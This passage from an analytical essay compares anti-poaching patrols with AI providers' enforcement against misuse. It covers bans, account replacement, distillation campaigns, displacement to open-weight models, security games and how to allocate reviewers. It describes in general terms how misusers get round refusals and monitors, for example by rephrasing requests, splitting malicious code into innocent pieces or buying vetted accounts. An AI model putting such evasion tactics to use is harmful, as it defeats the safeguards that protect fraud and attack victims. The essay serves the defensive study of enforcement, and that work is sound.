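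Lam and colleagues doubt that the patrols caused this increase. Teams trying to avoid capture should have made shorter trips, but these teams stayed for up to five months, and their long snare lines made their camps easier to find. The researchers think it more likely that the teams needed more snares because tigers and other large carnivores had become scarce. The example shows that the number of offenders and the amount of harm can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't prove that deterrence had filtered out the less committed poachers.

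The levelling-off in Viet Nam after 2016 is also consistent with a selection effect, though hunters moving to remote areas could explain it too. More broadly, most studies of deterrence count snares, and local hunters do much of the snaring. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about people with as much to gain as a rhino syndicate.

### What an AI misuser can see of enforcement

A user who asks for something forbidden may see a refusal, a warning, a notice that a weaker model has answered, or a ban on his account. He doesn't see a classifier flag his conversation, or a reviewer read it and decide not to act yet. Although these hidden checks can catch him, they can deter him only if he suspects they exist.

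Users can easily rephrase a refused request, so refusals probably discourage mainly those who weren't very interested. A persistent user may also learn from a refusal which wording to avoid.

Persistent users also learn more about the real risk. Suppose a provider's warnings lead two people to believe that each harmful request carries a 20% chance of a ban. One gives up immediately and never finds out whether that is true. The other sends 20 requests and keeps his account. If the risk were 20%, he would have had only about a 1% chance of keeping it that long, so he will conclude that the risk is much lower. Like the signs at Budongo, exaggerated warnings should work longest on people who don't test them.

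Publishing ban totals has limited value as a deterrent. A fraudster who reads Anthropic's totals can't work out his own risk of being caught, because he doesn't know how many people like him escaped. Case reports may deter more, since they show that the provider noticed a particular kind of scheme, but they could also teach readers what exposed the schemers.

Some determined misusers already expect detection and plan for it. The Chinese operators who recommended backup accounts evidently knew they might be caught, and they accepted that risk as a normal part of their work.

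### Trials of warnings on other online services

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), by Maimon, Alper and colleagues, reports two experiments on computers set up for attackers to break into. Some of the computers showed a warning banner once an intruder was inside, and others didn't. The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave immediately or break in less often.

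A later experiment, reported in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017), came closer to testing the selection effect. It separated intruders with full administrative control of a computer from those without it. A warning made intruders without administrative control less likely to enter commands, but had no such effect on those with it. Administrative control isn't a direct measure of determination, since it may reflect skill or luck, but the result is what one would expect if warnings mainly put off less capable intruders.

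Warnings can also affect ordinary rule-breakers. For *Short of Suspension* (2021), Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues messaged Twitter users who had used hateful language, warning them that Twitter had recently suspended an account they followed and could suspend theirs too. A single warning reduced the share of their tweets containing hateful language by up to 10%, and the effect lasted about a week.

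These trials suggest, but don't establish, that a warning from an AI provider would have a modest, short-lived effect, mostly on casual misusers. An intruder who reads a banner has already broken into the system, and a Twitter user breaks the rules in public under a name that followers know, whereas a ChatGPT user may lose only a newly created account. Providers' published counts of bans, refusals and appeals don't settle the question either, because they don't show what users did afterwards.

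A provider could test whether the risk of being caught deters misuse by sending a warning to a random half of the users it refuses and comparing how many in each half try again within a month. If 20% of users normally tried again and a warning cut that to 15%, about 900 users in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The provider would have to look for rephrased requests and new accounts as well as repeated flags, because warned users might hide their attempts instead of stopping. It should also word the warning carefully, since most of the people who receive it may be innocent.

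Testing the effect on determined misusers would take far more people. If they make up one in 50 of the users who get refused, the provider would need about 45,000 users in each group to include 900 of them. It would also need a way to recognise them before sending the warning, such as an earlier ban.

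## What offenders do after enforcement

A poacher who loses his snares can set new ones. If rangers arrest him, he can come back after paying the fine or serving the sentence. He can also hunt in a part of the forest where rangers seldom go. AI misusers can respond in the same ways, usually more easily.

### Replacing what rangers take

*The wildlife snaring crisis* (Gray, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) reports that rangers removed about 195,000 snares from five protected areas in Cambodia, Laos and Viet Nam between 2010 and 2015. In Cambodia's Southern Cardamom National Park, the number removed each year rose from 14,364 to 27,714. Gray and colleagues argue that removal alone is "largely ineffective" because patrols miss most snares and hunters can cheaply replace the rest.

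Removing a snare can cost far more than setting one. Tilker and colleagues' figures from Viet Nam are $20.50 to remove a snare and $1.13 to set it. Suppose a hunter has 100 snares and rangers remove a fifth of them every month. If he never replaced any, about 33 would be left after five months, or somewhat more if some were hard to find. If he replaces the lost snares every month, there are never fewer than 80. He spends $22.60 a month on replacements, while the park spends $410 on removals.

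Later evidence on snare removal is more favorable than the commentary by Gray and colleagues, which did not test it. Their list includes two Vietnamese reserves that Tilker and colleagues later studied. Annual removals there rose from 10,429 snares in 2011 to 23,183 in 2015, yet Tilker and colleagues estimate that the share of the reserves with snares fell from 50% in 2011 to about 27% in 2016. Removals may have risen because rangers searched harder or because hunters set more snares in fewer places. Either way, the rising count obscured some progress, although hunters were still setting snares across about a quarter of the area.

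To discourage hunters from replacing snares, Gray and colleagues want governments to outlaw carrying snares, or the materials for them, in and around protected areas. A hunter would then risk arrest every time he restocked, as well as spending another $1.13. They also recommend prosecuting the people who set snares, giving villagers incentives not to hunt, and reducing demand for wild meat.

When a provider refuses an AI user's request, the user can try a different one without losing anything. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that it linked to a Russian-speaking developer of malicious software. ChatGPT had refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for pieces of code with innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. This workaround takes some skill, so the refusals might have stopped a beginner. OpenAI found no evidence that the developer gained anything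 unavailable from public sources.

### Coming back after a punishment

Poachers in Queen Elizabeth National Park seldom faced punishment. Xu and colleagues counted 54 arrests and fines there, fewer than eight a year, among 89,491 patrol observations of all kinds. Rangers saw poachers another 57 times but failed to catch them. The counts don't identify anyone, so they can't show how many of those punished went back to poaching.

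Prison keeps a poacher out of the forest for a while even if it doesn't deter him, and deportation did the same with the Cambodian poachers in Kenyir. An AI ban keeps a misuser out only if the provider recognises them when they sign up again. Otherwise, they can return by opening a new account.

Suppose an account costs $20 and the provider catches 95% of attempts before they succeed. Under Becker's condition, an attempt worth R dollars pays if 0.05 × R is more than 0.95 × $20, so any misuse worth more than $380 still pays. That is the cost of the 19 accounts a misuser loses, on average, before an attempt succeeds. The table shows how this break-even value changes with the price of an account and the share of attempts the provider catches.

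| Cost of a new account | Provider catches 95% | Provider catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $380 | $1,980 |
| $100 | $1,900 | $9,900 |
| $500 | $9,500 | $49,500 |

Cutting the share of attempts that go undetected from 5% to 1% therefore has about the same effect as making accounts five times as expensive. But the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A misuser who learns how to avoid detection from 19 failed attempts may lose far fewer accounts next time.

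The provider can respond by banning linked accounts together. If a misuser has 50 accounts and one detection gets them all banned, each detection costs him $1,000, and the break-even value at a 95% detection rate rises to $19,000. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI doing this to groups that copy its models, banning thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. But links can be innocent, since colleagues may share a payment card and students may share a network.

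### Bans that didn't last

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes the return of a Russian influence operation called Stop News, which the company had disrupted a year earlier. The operators again used ChatGPT to write for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, but they made far fewer images with it and used other companies' tools to make videos. VIGINUM, a French government agency, also noted that the operation's AI-generated images had become much rarer since OpenAI and Meta published reports about it. The operators may have cut back on images because the images had helped to expose them.

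Stop News had little success after its return. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025. That doesn't show that the first ban hurt Stop News, because OpenAI now thinks it originally overestimated the operation's reach.

Other groups spread their work across so many accounts that losing one hardly matters. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

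A campaign against OpenAI in July was spread much more thinly across users. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days, an average of four each. A rule that flags an account only after five alarms could easily miss most of those users. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI had first noticed the campaign four weeks earlier. It isn't certain that all the activity was connected.

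At $20 each, 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000. Training a model from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026). Copying replaces only part of that work, but the price of new accounts would hardly deter a company that could save even a few million dollars.

These cases can't show how often banned users return, because a provider recognises a returning misuser only if his new activity resembles his old activity. It can't tell from its records whether someone gave up or came back better disguised.

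### Identity checks and vetted access

Providers can make it harder for banned users to return by checking who is signing up. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes it says people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. A programme that gives trusted researchers special access can let impostors in if its checks are weak. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign. OpenAI says it also took steps, which it did not specify, to make it harder for the Cambodian scam group to regain access. Neither company appears to have published how many banned users these measures kept out.

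Offenders can get around an identity check by paying a higher price for an account whose seller has already passed it. Johnson reports that, according to security experts, Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black or grey markets. A photograph of a document may not prove much either, since the Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT to create images of forged passports.

The burden on honest users depends heavily on whom the provider checks. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 of 10 million users are misusers. If 2% of honest people fail the check or give up, checking everybody would shut out about 200,000 honest users. Checking only those whom the classifier flags would shut out about 1,000 honest users and still reach 950 of the misusers. Even then, some of the people shut out would have good reasons for refusing. A Chinese dissident living abroad may not want any company to hold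 a copy of her passport, particularly if the police at home are looking for her.

Vetted access limits the check to people who want the riskiest capabilities. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos, with its looser safeguards, only to approved organisations. An approved organisation also has more to lose. If getting approved again would take $5,000 of staff time, the break-even value at a 95% chance of being caught rises from $380 to $95,000. That should discourage a laboratory from breaking the rules, but not somebody who has stolen its password.

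### Whether poachers move next door

Raising the cost of returning may just send offenders somewhere else. Xu and colleagues report that this happens in Queen Elizabeth National Park. To test for displacement, they took the version of their model that uses past finds and added finds in the surrounding squares:

aᵢ + β × current effort + ρ × past finds + η × past finds nearby

A positive η means that finds nearby tend to precede finds in the square itself. η was 0.399 for blocks of 3 by 3 squares, 0.383 for 5 by 5, and 0.562 for 7 by 7. An increase of one standard deviation in past finds nearby therefore went with 47% to 75% higher odds of a find in the square. Xu and colleagues conclude that increased patrols push poachers into neighbouring areas.

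However, the new variable counts poaching that rangers found nearby, not how much they patrolled there, and poaching tends to cluster. The model gives every square its own attractiveness, which accounts for permanent clusters, such as those around a waterhole, but not temporary ones. Suppose a gang sets snares across nine squares and works there for six months. In the first three months, rangers find snares in four of the squares. In the next three, they find the snares they had missed in the other five. The poaching seems to have moved to nearby squares, even though the gang was working in all nine throughout.

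The size of the effect also makes displacement a doubtful explanation. In the version with 3 by 3 blocks, ρ is −0.098, so a past find lowers the odds of poaching in its own square only slightly. If finds vary about equally from square to square, then on the model's scale each find raises poaching in the eight surrounding squares by at least four times as much, in total, as it lowers poaching in its own. Taken literally, this means that removing snares makes poaching worse overall. But Xu and colleagues say the displacement they found doesn't make patrols futile. Clustering explains the large positive number without implying that patrols backfire.

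If poachers were moving to adjacent squares, the nearest squares should probably matter most. Xu and colleagues write that the effect is strongest in the smallest block, but their published coefficients are largest for the biggest block. The paper reports no standard errors, so the differences between blocks may be due to chance.

Poachers may still move away from patrols. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier study that found less poaching within 8 km of patrol posts, but that could happen whether poachers gave up or went further out. A better test would be to send extra patrols to randomly chosen squares and see whether poaching rose around those squares.

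### How much displacement cancels

Displacement is usually partial. Suppose extra patrols cut the number of snares in one valley from 100 to 60, while the number in the surrounding area rises from 200 to 210. If hunters moved those ten extra snares from the valley, displacement accounts for a quarter of the valley's reduction, and there are still 30 fewer snares overall. A manager who looked only at the valley would overstate the reduction by ten snares. One who saw the increase next door and concluded that patrols merely move poachers around would make a larger error, because they would miss the overall reduction of 30.

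The effect of displacement also depends on how much harm each moved snare does. If a share m of the prevented offences moves elsewhere, and each does h times as much harm there, displacement cancels the whole benefit only when m × h reaches 1. If a quarter of the snares moved, each would have to do four times as much harm, which could happen if the next valley held the park's last tigers.

Research on ordinary crime also suggests that displacement is usually partial. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder in particular places, such as cameras and better street lighting. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or forms that the measures hadn't targeted. In the 13 studies where they could work out the net effect on nearby areas, the displaced crime tended to be smaller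 than the reduction.

That is encouraging for parks but may not carry over to AI, because an AI user can open another provider's website in seconds, while a burglar who switches towns has to travel and learn new streets.

### Using another provider

OpenAI's October 2025 report links an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI noticed the connection because Anthropic had published its findings. The same people evidently used both companies' models, though they may have done so before OpenAI banned them as well as afterward.

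A refusal can also lead a user to move only part of the work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. About two weeks after the refusal, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign.

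The user had already listed the campaign's six main elements in the request, so the refusal may have hindered the operators very little. The campaign didn't achieve much anyway. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, and the user admitted in their own report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Losing access to ChatGPT doesn't necessarily stop an operation that is already running. In another case from the October 2025 report, OpenAI banned accounts used to write political posts about the Philippines and Vietnam. Part of the network was still posting on X after the ban.

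### Open-weight models as a refuge

The user in the Takaichi case described teams running open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but a provider can't stop such use by acting on its own accounts. Rescorla concludes that it is "not practical" to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI, largely because they can use open models, and that policy should focus on limiting the resulting harm.

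He notes that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leading closed ones, though in some tests the newest do as well on certain tasks. A provider can therefore take away only its model's advantage over the best open one. If a fraudster can make $1,000 with a closed model and $900 with an open one, perfect enforcement would cost him $100. The gap is probably small for writing scam messages, which older models do well. It could be the entire $1,000 for something only the newest models can do, until an open model catches up.

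Open models aren't yet a perfect substitute. The most capable ones need specialised hardware, and some people who could use them don't. The Chinese operators who wrote posts against American data centres used ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose an American model.

Providers can also reply that delay and extra cost have some value even if misuse continues. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's approach to copying. According to 新智元's summary, the aim is to give copiers less material, more slowly and at a higher cost. OpenAI tested the value of withholding material by training two versions of the same small model. The one trained on a stronger model's full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on the summaries and answers that users normally see.

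If copying helps open models catch up, stopping the copiers also delays everyone who would misuse those models. Anthropic adds that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses the copying campaigns to argue for export controls, so outsiders have reason to want better evidence. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how many months of delay its enforcement has caused.

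The value of those months depends on how defenders use them. Suppose a closed model can find a type of software flaw that open models will miss for another eight months. If software companies use it to fix 60% of those flaws in the meantime, attackers with open models will have 40% left to exploit. If they fix none, the delay still spares people eight months of attacks, but the attacks will be just as bad when they come. Fraud is a harder case because the people scammers target have no equivalent of a software update.

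## Deciding where to look when offenders respond

If poachers move when patrols do, a manager can't just send every patrol to the place with the most wildlife. A security game is a mathematical model of this problem. A defender spreads limited protection over several targets, and an attacker who knows the defender's plan chooses the target that benefits him most. The defender therefore needs a plan that works even when the attacker knows it.

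### Two areas and one patrol

Suppose a poacher can hunt in a richer area, where a trip is worth 10 to him, or a poorer one, where it is worth 4. The park has one patrol, which spends a share x of its time in the richer area and the rest in the poorer one. Assume for now that the patrol always finds his snares if it is in the same area, and that he then loses his catch but pays no fine. He can expect to gain 10(1 − x) in the richer area and 4x in the poorer one.

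If the patrol never leaves the richer area, he hunts in the poorer one and gains 4. If it divides its time equally, he hunts in the richer one and gains 5. The patrol does best when both areas are equally attractive:

10(1 − x) = 4x

This gives x = 10/14, or about 71%, and leaves the poacher an expected gain of 2.86 in either area. The patrol therefore searches the richer area five days a week, but it has to pick the days at random. If it always searched the poorer area at weekends, he would hunt in the richer one then.

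Suppose the patrol finds only 20% of the snares, roughly the share that search teams found in Cambodia. Even if the patrol always stays in the richer area, hunting there is still worth 8 to the poacher, twice as much as in the poorer area. No patrol schedule can make him switch areas, so the patrol may as well stay in the richer one and reduce his catch by a fifth.

A fine of F lowers the value of the permanently patrolled area to 8 − 0.2F, which is less than 4 only if F exceeds 20. In general, the patrol can steer him away only if

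d(R₁ + F) > R₁ − R₂

where d is the detection probability and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards in the richer and poorer areas. Without a fine, d would have to exceed 60% in this example. The figure of 20 also assumes that he pays every time rangers find his snares. If they can trace only one found snare in fifty to its owner, the fine has to exceed 1,000, a hundred times what he could gain from a trip.

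Relying on models that assume good detection can therefore lead to bad decisions. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018), a survey of the field, sets out the standard formula, in which an attacker gets a reward if the target is unprotected and a penalty if it is protected. Having rangers in a forest doesn't make it protected in that sense. A park that used the formula would send its patrol to the poorer area two days a week, although this poacher was never going to hunt there. That would raise his expected gain in the richer area from 8 to about 8.6.

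Scheduling works better when the areas are similar in value. If the poorer area were worth 9 instead of 4, any detection probability above 10% would let the patrol influence where the poacher goes. At 20%, the patrol should spend about 74% of its time in the richer area.

### From airport attackers to poachers

Researchers first used security games to protect airports, ports and trains. In these models, the attacker studies the guards and then strikes once. De Nittis and Trovò explain why that pattern doesn't fit poachers, who strike repeatedly, put less effort into watching patrols, and leave far more data.

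To allow for attackers who don't always pick the best target, researchers adopted a model called quantal response. The chance that an attacker picks target t is

e^(λUₜ) / Σ e^(λU)

where Uₜ is what he expects to gain there, the sum covers all the targets, and λ measures how carefully he chooses. If λ is zero, he picks at random. If it is very large, he always takes the best target. With λ at 0.5 and no patrols, a poacher choosing between areas worth 10 and 4 picks the richer one 95% of the time. A permanent patrol that lowers its value to 8 reduces that to 88%. So a patrol with poor detection can move some hunting after all, but not much.

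Later versions replaced the expected gain with a weighted sum of the reward, the penalty and the chance of meeting a patrol. Researchers estimated the weights from experiments in which people played the attacker. The results implied that patrols attracted attackers, even though the players had mostly chosen targets with moderate to very low protection. A further version, SHARP, fixed this by letting perceived risk differ from real risk. Players overestimated high risks and underestimated low and moderate ones. They also tended to return to the kinds of target where they had succeeded. If poachers think the same way, a 20% risk will deter them less than the formula predicts, though people playing a laboratory game have much less to lose.

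Models built on this theory did poorly on real patrol records. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) tested CAPTURE, then the leading model, on 13 years of data from Queen Elizabeth National Park. CAPTURE estimates where poachers will attack and, separately, whether rangers would notice. It sometimes predicted an almost certain attack in about 80% of the park, which is too broad to help decide where to send a patrol. It also took hours to run on a computing cluster.

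Kar and colleagues replaced it with INTERCEPT, a set of five models based on decision trees, which are chains of simple questions about features such as animal density and distance to a road. INTERCEPT predicts an attack where most of the five do. In the 2014 test data, rangers had found poaching in only about 3% of the squares, but in 37% of those that INTERCEPT flagged. It flagged 45% of the squares with finds. In 2015, 63% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 41% of the squares with finds. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed the roughly 10% of test squares that had the same features as training squares but the opposite outcome.

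The better model therefore did not treat poachers as weighing their options. INTERCEPT became part of PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a long-running project that predicts where poaching is likely and then plans patrol routes. The version in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* uses game theory again to plan patrols, but it gives each square its own poacher, who either sets snares there or doesn't. He can respond to patrols by giving up, but not by moving to another square.

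### What happened in the field tests

Kar and colleagues chose two areas, each about nine square kilometres, that rangers seldom visited and INTERCEPT rated as risky. In one month, rangers there recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 in and around those areas since 2003. They found an elephant that poachers had killed for its tusks, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares not yet set.

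Nineteen of the 25 findings were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes, all from the second week. Without trespassing, there were six findings, compared with an average of about two. Rangers had rarely patrolled the areas before, so a month of deliberate searching should have found more than usual even if the predictions were worthless. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* calls the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

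The ecologist Rob Critchlow and his colleagues tried a simpler method in the same park. Twelve years of ranger records showed that poaching locations changed little from year to year, so the researchers used the records to predict where illegal activity would occur and encouraged patrols to go there. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *WILDLIFE CRIMEFIGHTING BREAKTHROUGH* (2016) reports that detections rose by as much as 250% with no extra rangers. That is the largest increase, so the typical one was smaller. According to the University of York's *Poaching patrol* (2016), different offences tend to happen in different places, so a park that concentrates its patrols on one offence will find less of another.

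The tests in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* had a better design. In Murchison Falls and in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, the researchers picked seldom-patrolled areas with high, medium and low predicted risk. They sent rangers to all three without telling them each area's predicted risk. The table combines two rounds of tests in each park. The last column is calculated from the published distances.

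| Park and predicted risk | Searched squares with poaching | Squares with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 43% | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 22% | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 13% | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 33% | 12.0 |
| Srepok, medium | 11% | 3.9 |
| Srepok, low | 0% | 0 |

The Srepok result is convincing because rangers covered similar distances in all three risk groups and found poaching three times as often in high-risk squares as in medium-risk ones. At Murchison Falls they patrolled about 5 km in each high-risk square and about 2 km in each medium-risk one, so part of the difference could come from searching harder. For each kilometre patrolled, they found poaching in slightly more medium-risk squares than high-risk ones. That measure is biased against the high-risk squares, since a square counts only once however much rangers find in it, but the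 evidence from Murchison Falls is still weaker than it looks from the percentages.

The rangers had tended to go to the high-risk squares without knowing the predictions. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the predictions match expert knowledge, but it also means the rangers already knew some of what the software predicted. None of these trials compared routes the software planned with routes rangers planned for the same areas and number of days.

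*Stay Ahead of Poachers* also reports that planning routes to allow for uncertainty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but no ranger walked those routes. The researchers scored two sets of computer-planned patrols on a formula that penalises uncertain predictions. One set had been designed to maximise that formula, so it was almost certain to score higher.

### Whether more finds mean less poaching

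In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. They found poaching in 32 squares that month, but the two-month results for the test areas include only 19, so at least 13 of the 32 were probably elsewhere in the park, and the rangers' finds can't all be credited to the predictions. *Conservation tools* reports that machine-planned patrols at Huangnihe, a Chinese reserve, found 42 snares in December 2019, also more than earlier patrols had found.

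None of these increases shows that poaching fell. Suppose a park has 80 snares in the north and 20 in the south, and a patrol finds 20% of the snares in whichever half it searches. If software moves the patrol from south to north, its finds rise from 4 to 16 even though poachers have changed nothing. If poachers then set a quarter fewer snares everywhere, the patrol finds 12, still three times as many as it found in the south. The University of York's headline says the new methods "decrease illegal activities", but the article reports only that rangers detected more of them.

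Removing 1,000 snares probably saved many animals and may have discouraged some poachers. To show that it discouraged poachers, researchers would have to search the same places again later, with the same effort, and compare them with places where the software hadn't sent anyone. Dobson and colleagues showed that finds per unit of effort are an unreliable guide to deterrence, and this measure is even harder to interpret when software sends patrols to places likely to have more snares.

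### Known hotspots and unexplored ground

The route planner in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* avoids places where its predictions are uncertain. Those are mostly places that rangers have seldom visited, such as the south-east of Murchison Falls. This makes sense for a patrol that wants to find snares this month. But if every patrol follows this advice, rangers will never learn whether poachers are using the south-east. The researchers note that rangers could instead use the uncertainty map to choose places to explore.

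Patrols that rely on past records take a long time to become effective. Using a simulator built from real poaching data, Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021) found in *Dual-Mandate Patrols* that a park would need six years of records to identify the ten most important of 100 places. They treat the choice of patrols as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler must decide how long to keep trying new machines before settling on the one that seems to pay best.

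A common solution gives each place a score equal to its average success rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:

score = average + √(3 ln t / 2n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n the number of visits to that place. Suppose that after 500 rounds, rangers have found snares on 30% of 200 visits to a waterhole and on 10% of 20 visits to a remote valley. The waterhole scores 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.52 and the valley 0.10 + 0.68 = 0.78, so the next patrol goes to the valley. If the valley keeps yielding finds on only 10% of visits, its bonus shrinks, and after about 35 more visits the algorithm returns to the waterhole.

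Thirty-five patrols is a lot to use on one poor valley, and a park has hundreds of valleys. The algorithm in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, called LIZARD, learns faster by assuming that places with similar terrain, wildlife and access have similar amounts of poaching. If rangers know a very similar valley well and it scores 0.35, LIZARD might cap the unexplored valley's score at 0.40, allowing 0.05 for the differences between the two. The patrol would then stay at the waterhole. LIZARD also assumes that searching a place harder never reduces the expected finds, so results at one level of effort help it estimate results at another.

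LIZARD uses finds from old patrols to estimate averages, but ignores the number of old visits when it calculates the bonus. If it counted them, a hotspot with thousands of past visits would get almost no bonus, and the algorithm would start by sending patrols to places that rangers had good reason to avoid. Xu and colleagues report that LIZARD did far better than earlier algorithms on poaching data from Cambodia, where Srepok is, but this has not yet been shown on live patrols.

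However, LIZARD assumes that poachers don't respond to patrols. In its model, the same patrol effort in a given place always has the same chance of finding something. A real poacher might move into the remote valley because it resembles places where rangers have stopped looking. The algorithm would then be slow to detect the change, because its evidence from similar valleys would be out of date.

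### Inferring poaching that nobody found

In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from sparse records by estimating poaching separately from its detection, as occupancy models do. Their program, WildFlow, gives each square a hidden probability r that poaching happens there in a given month. Each visit has its own probability of detecting poaching, which depends on the terrain and the distance walked. Suppose r is 30% and each of three visits has a 20% chance of detecting poaching if it is happening. If all three find nothing, the probability of poaching falls to 18%, rather than to zero as it would if the program treated a blank record as proof of absence.

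To estimate r, WildFlow starts with the predictions of a simple linear model and adds some random variation. A neural network then adjusts the estimates for all the squares together in small steps, passing information between neighbours. Generative models like this usually start from pure noise and need more data than parks have. Nobody knows the true values of r, so the researchers first train another network to find the values that best explain the patrol records, and use those as the target.

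Kong and colleagues tested WildFlow on past records from the two Ugandan parks. They scored it on precision and recall combined across all possible cut-offs, where 1 is perfect. WildFlow averaged 0.411 at Murchison Falls and 0.205 at Queen Elizabeth, 7.0% and 10.2% better than the best other method in each park. The absolute gains are small (0.027 and 0.019), and in one year at Murchison Falls another method scored 0.526 to WildFlow's 0.409.

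Allowing for missed detections made a bigger difference than the generative model did. WildFlow's average at Murchison Falls fell to about 0.30 without the part that models detection, while an ordinary logistic regression that modeled detection scored 0.367. A park with few data scientists could therefore get most of the benefit from a much simpler method.

The test still can't show how well WildFlow finds hidden poaching. Kong and colleagues concentrated on areas around the squares with the most recorded poaching, and they could check the predictions only against what rangers found. They plan field pilots at Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park, with similar patrol effort in high-, medium- and low-risk squares. The even effort would avoid the problem that weakened the earlier Murchison Falls result, where some areas were searched more than others.

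### Dividing reviewers' time

An AI provider has to divide its reviewers' hours among flags for fraud, cyberattacks, weapons work and other misuse. The nearest tested model comes from hospitals, where staff sometimes look up patients' records without a good reason. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that on a working day, Vanderbilt University Medical Center's system logged about 1.8 million accesses to records and raised more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officers could check.

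Yan and colleagues argue that if auditors always check the most serious type of alert first, staff who know this can stick to violations that raise a less serious type. In their game, the auditor sets a maximum budget for each type of alert and picks the order of checking at random, using probabilities that make the offender's best option worth as little as possible. An offender's chance of being caught depends on the share of similar alerts that the auditor checks.

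Suppose an AI provider's reviewers can read 100 flags a day. Its classifiers raise 100 flags for a serious kind of misuse, worth 10 to an offender, and 400 for a lesser kind, worth 4. If reviewers always read the serious flags first, they never reach the others, and an offender can safely gain 4 from the lesser kind. If they instead read 64 of the serious flags and 36 of the lesser ones, chosen at random, an offender can expect to gain about 3.6 from either kind. That is only about 9% less than 4, because 36 reviews cover just 9% of the lesser flags.

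This example assumes that every offence raises a flag and that reviewers always recognise it. By the earlier formula, a provider can steer an offender who loses almost nothing from a ban only if it catches more than 60% of serious offences when it reads every flag. OpenAI's monitor caught 80.6% of the cyber misuse in the company's own test, so reviewers would have to recognise about three-quarters of the misuse it flagged, which is plausible for ordinary cases. In this respect a security game suits a provider better than a park, though a determined misuser who has found a type of request that the monitor misses is in the same position as the poacher facing a 20% patrol.

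Offenders also have to be willing to switch. A poacher can set his snares in another valley, but a fraudster is unlikely to take up biological weapons just because reviewers are reading fewer biology flags. He is more likely to disguise the same fraud as something that raises a less closely watched flag, such as marketing. A provider should therefore apply the game to different ways of committing the same kind of misuse. It makes more sense to divide review time between unrelated kinds of misuse by putting each extra hour where it prevents the most harm.

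### Misuse that the detectors have never seen

A provider that trains its classifiers only on confirmed cases can miss new kinds of misuse, just as a park that patrols only known hotspots can miss poaching elsewhere. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of fraud a month and 1,000 cases of a new kind of misuse. A classifier trained on past fraud catches 800 of the fraud cases and 50 of the others, so 94% of the confirmed cases for training the next version are fraud. If the new kind doubles to 2,000 cases, the provider catches 100 of them and may conclude that it makes up 11% of misuse, when it actually makes up two-thirds.

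Reading some conversations at random breaks this circle, because the choice doesn't depend on what the classifier can already detect. The purpose here is to discover new kinds of misuse, though random reading can also measure how common misuse is. Reviewers who spend a minute on each conversation can read 30,000 in 500 hours. If a kind of misuse occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, they would expect to see it about three times and would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a kind that occurs in one in a million, the chance is only 3%.

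If reviewers spent those 500 hours on flags instead, at ten minutes per flag and 2% precision, they would find about 60 cases rather than three. A provider therefore shouldn't read mostly at random. But it may learn very little from another 60 cases of familiar fraud, whereas three cases of something new could lead to a classifier that catches thousands. Setting aside perhaps a tenth of reviewers' time for random reading seems sensible, provided they can recognise unfamiliar misuse.

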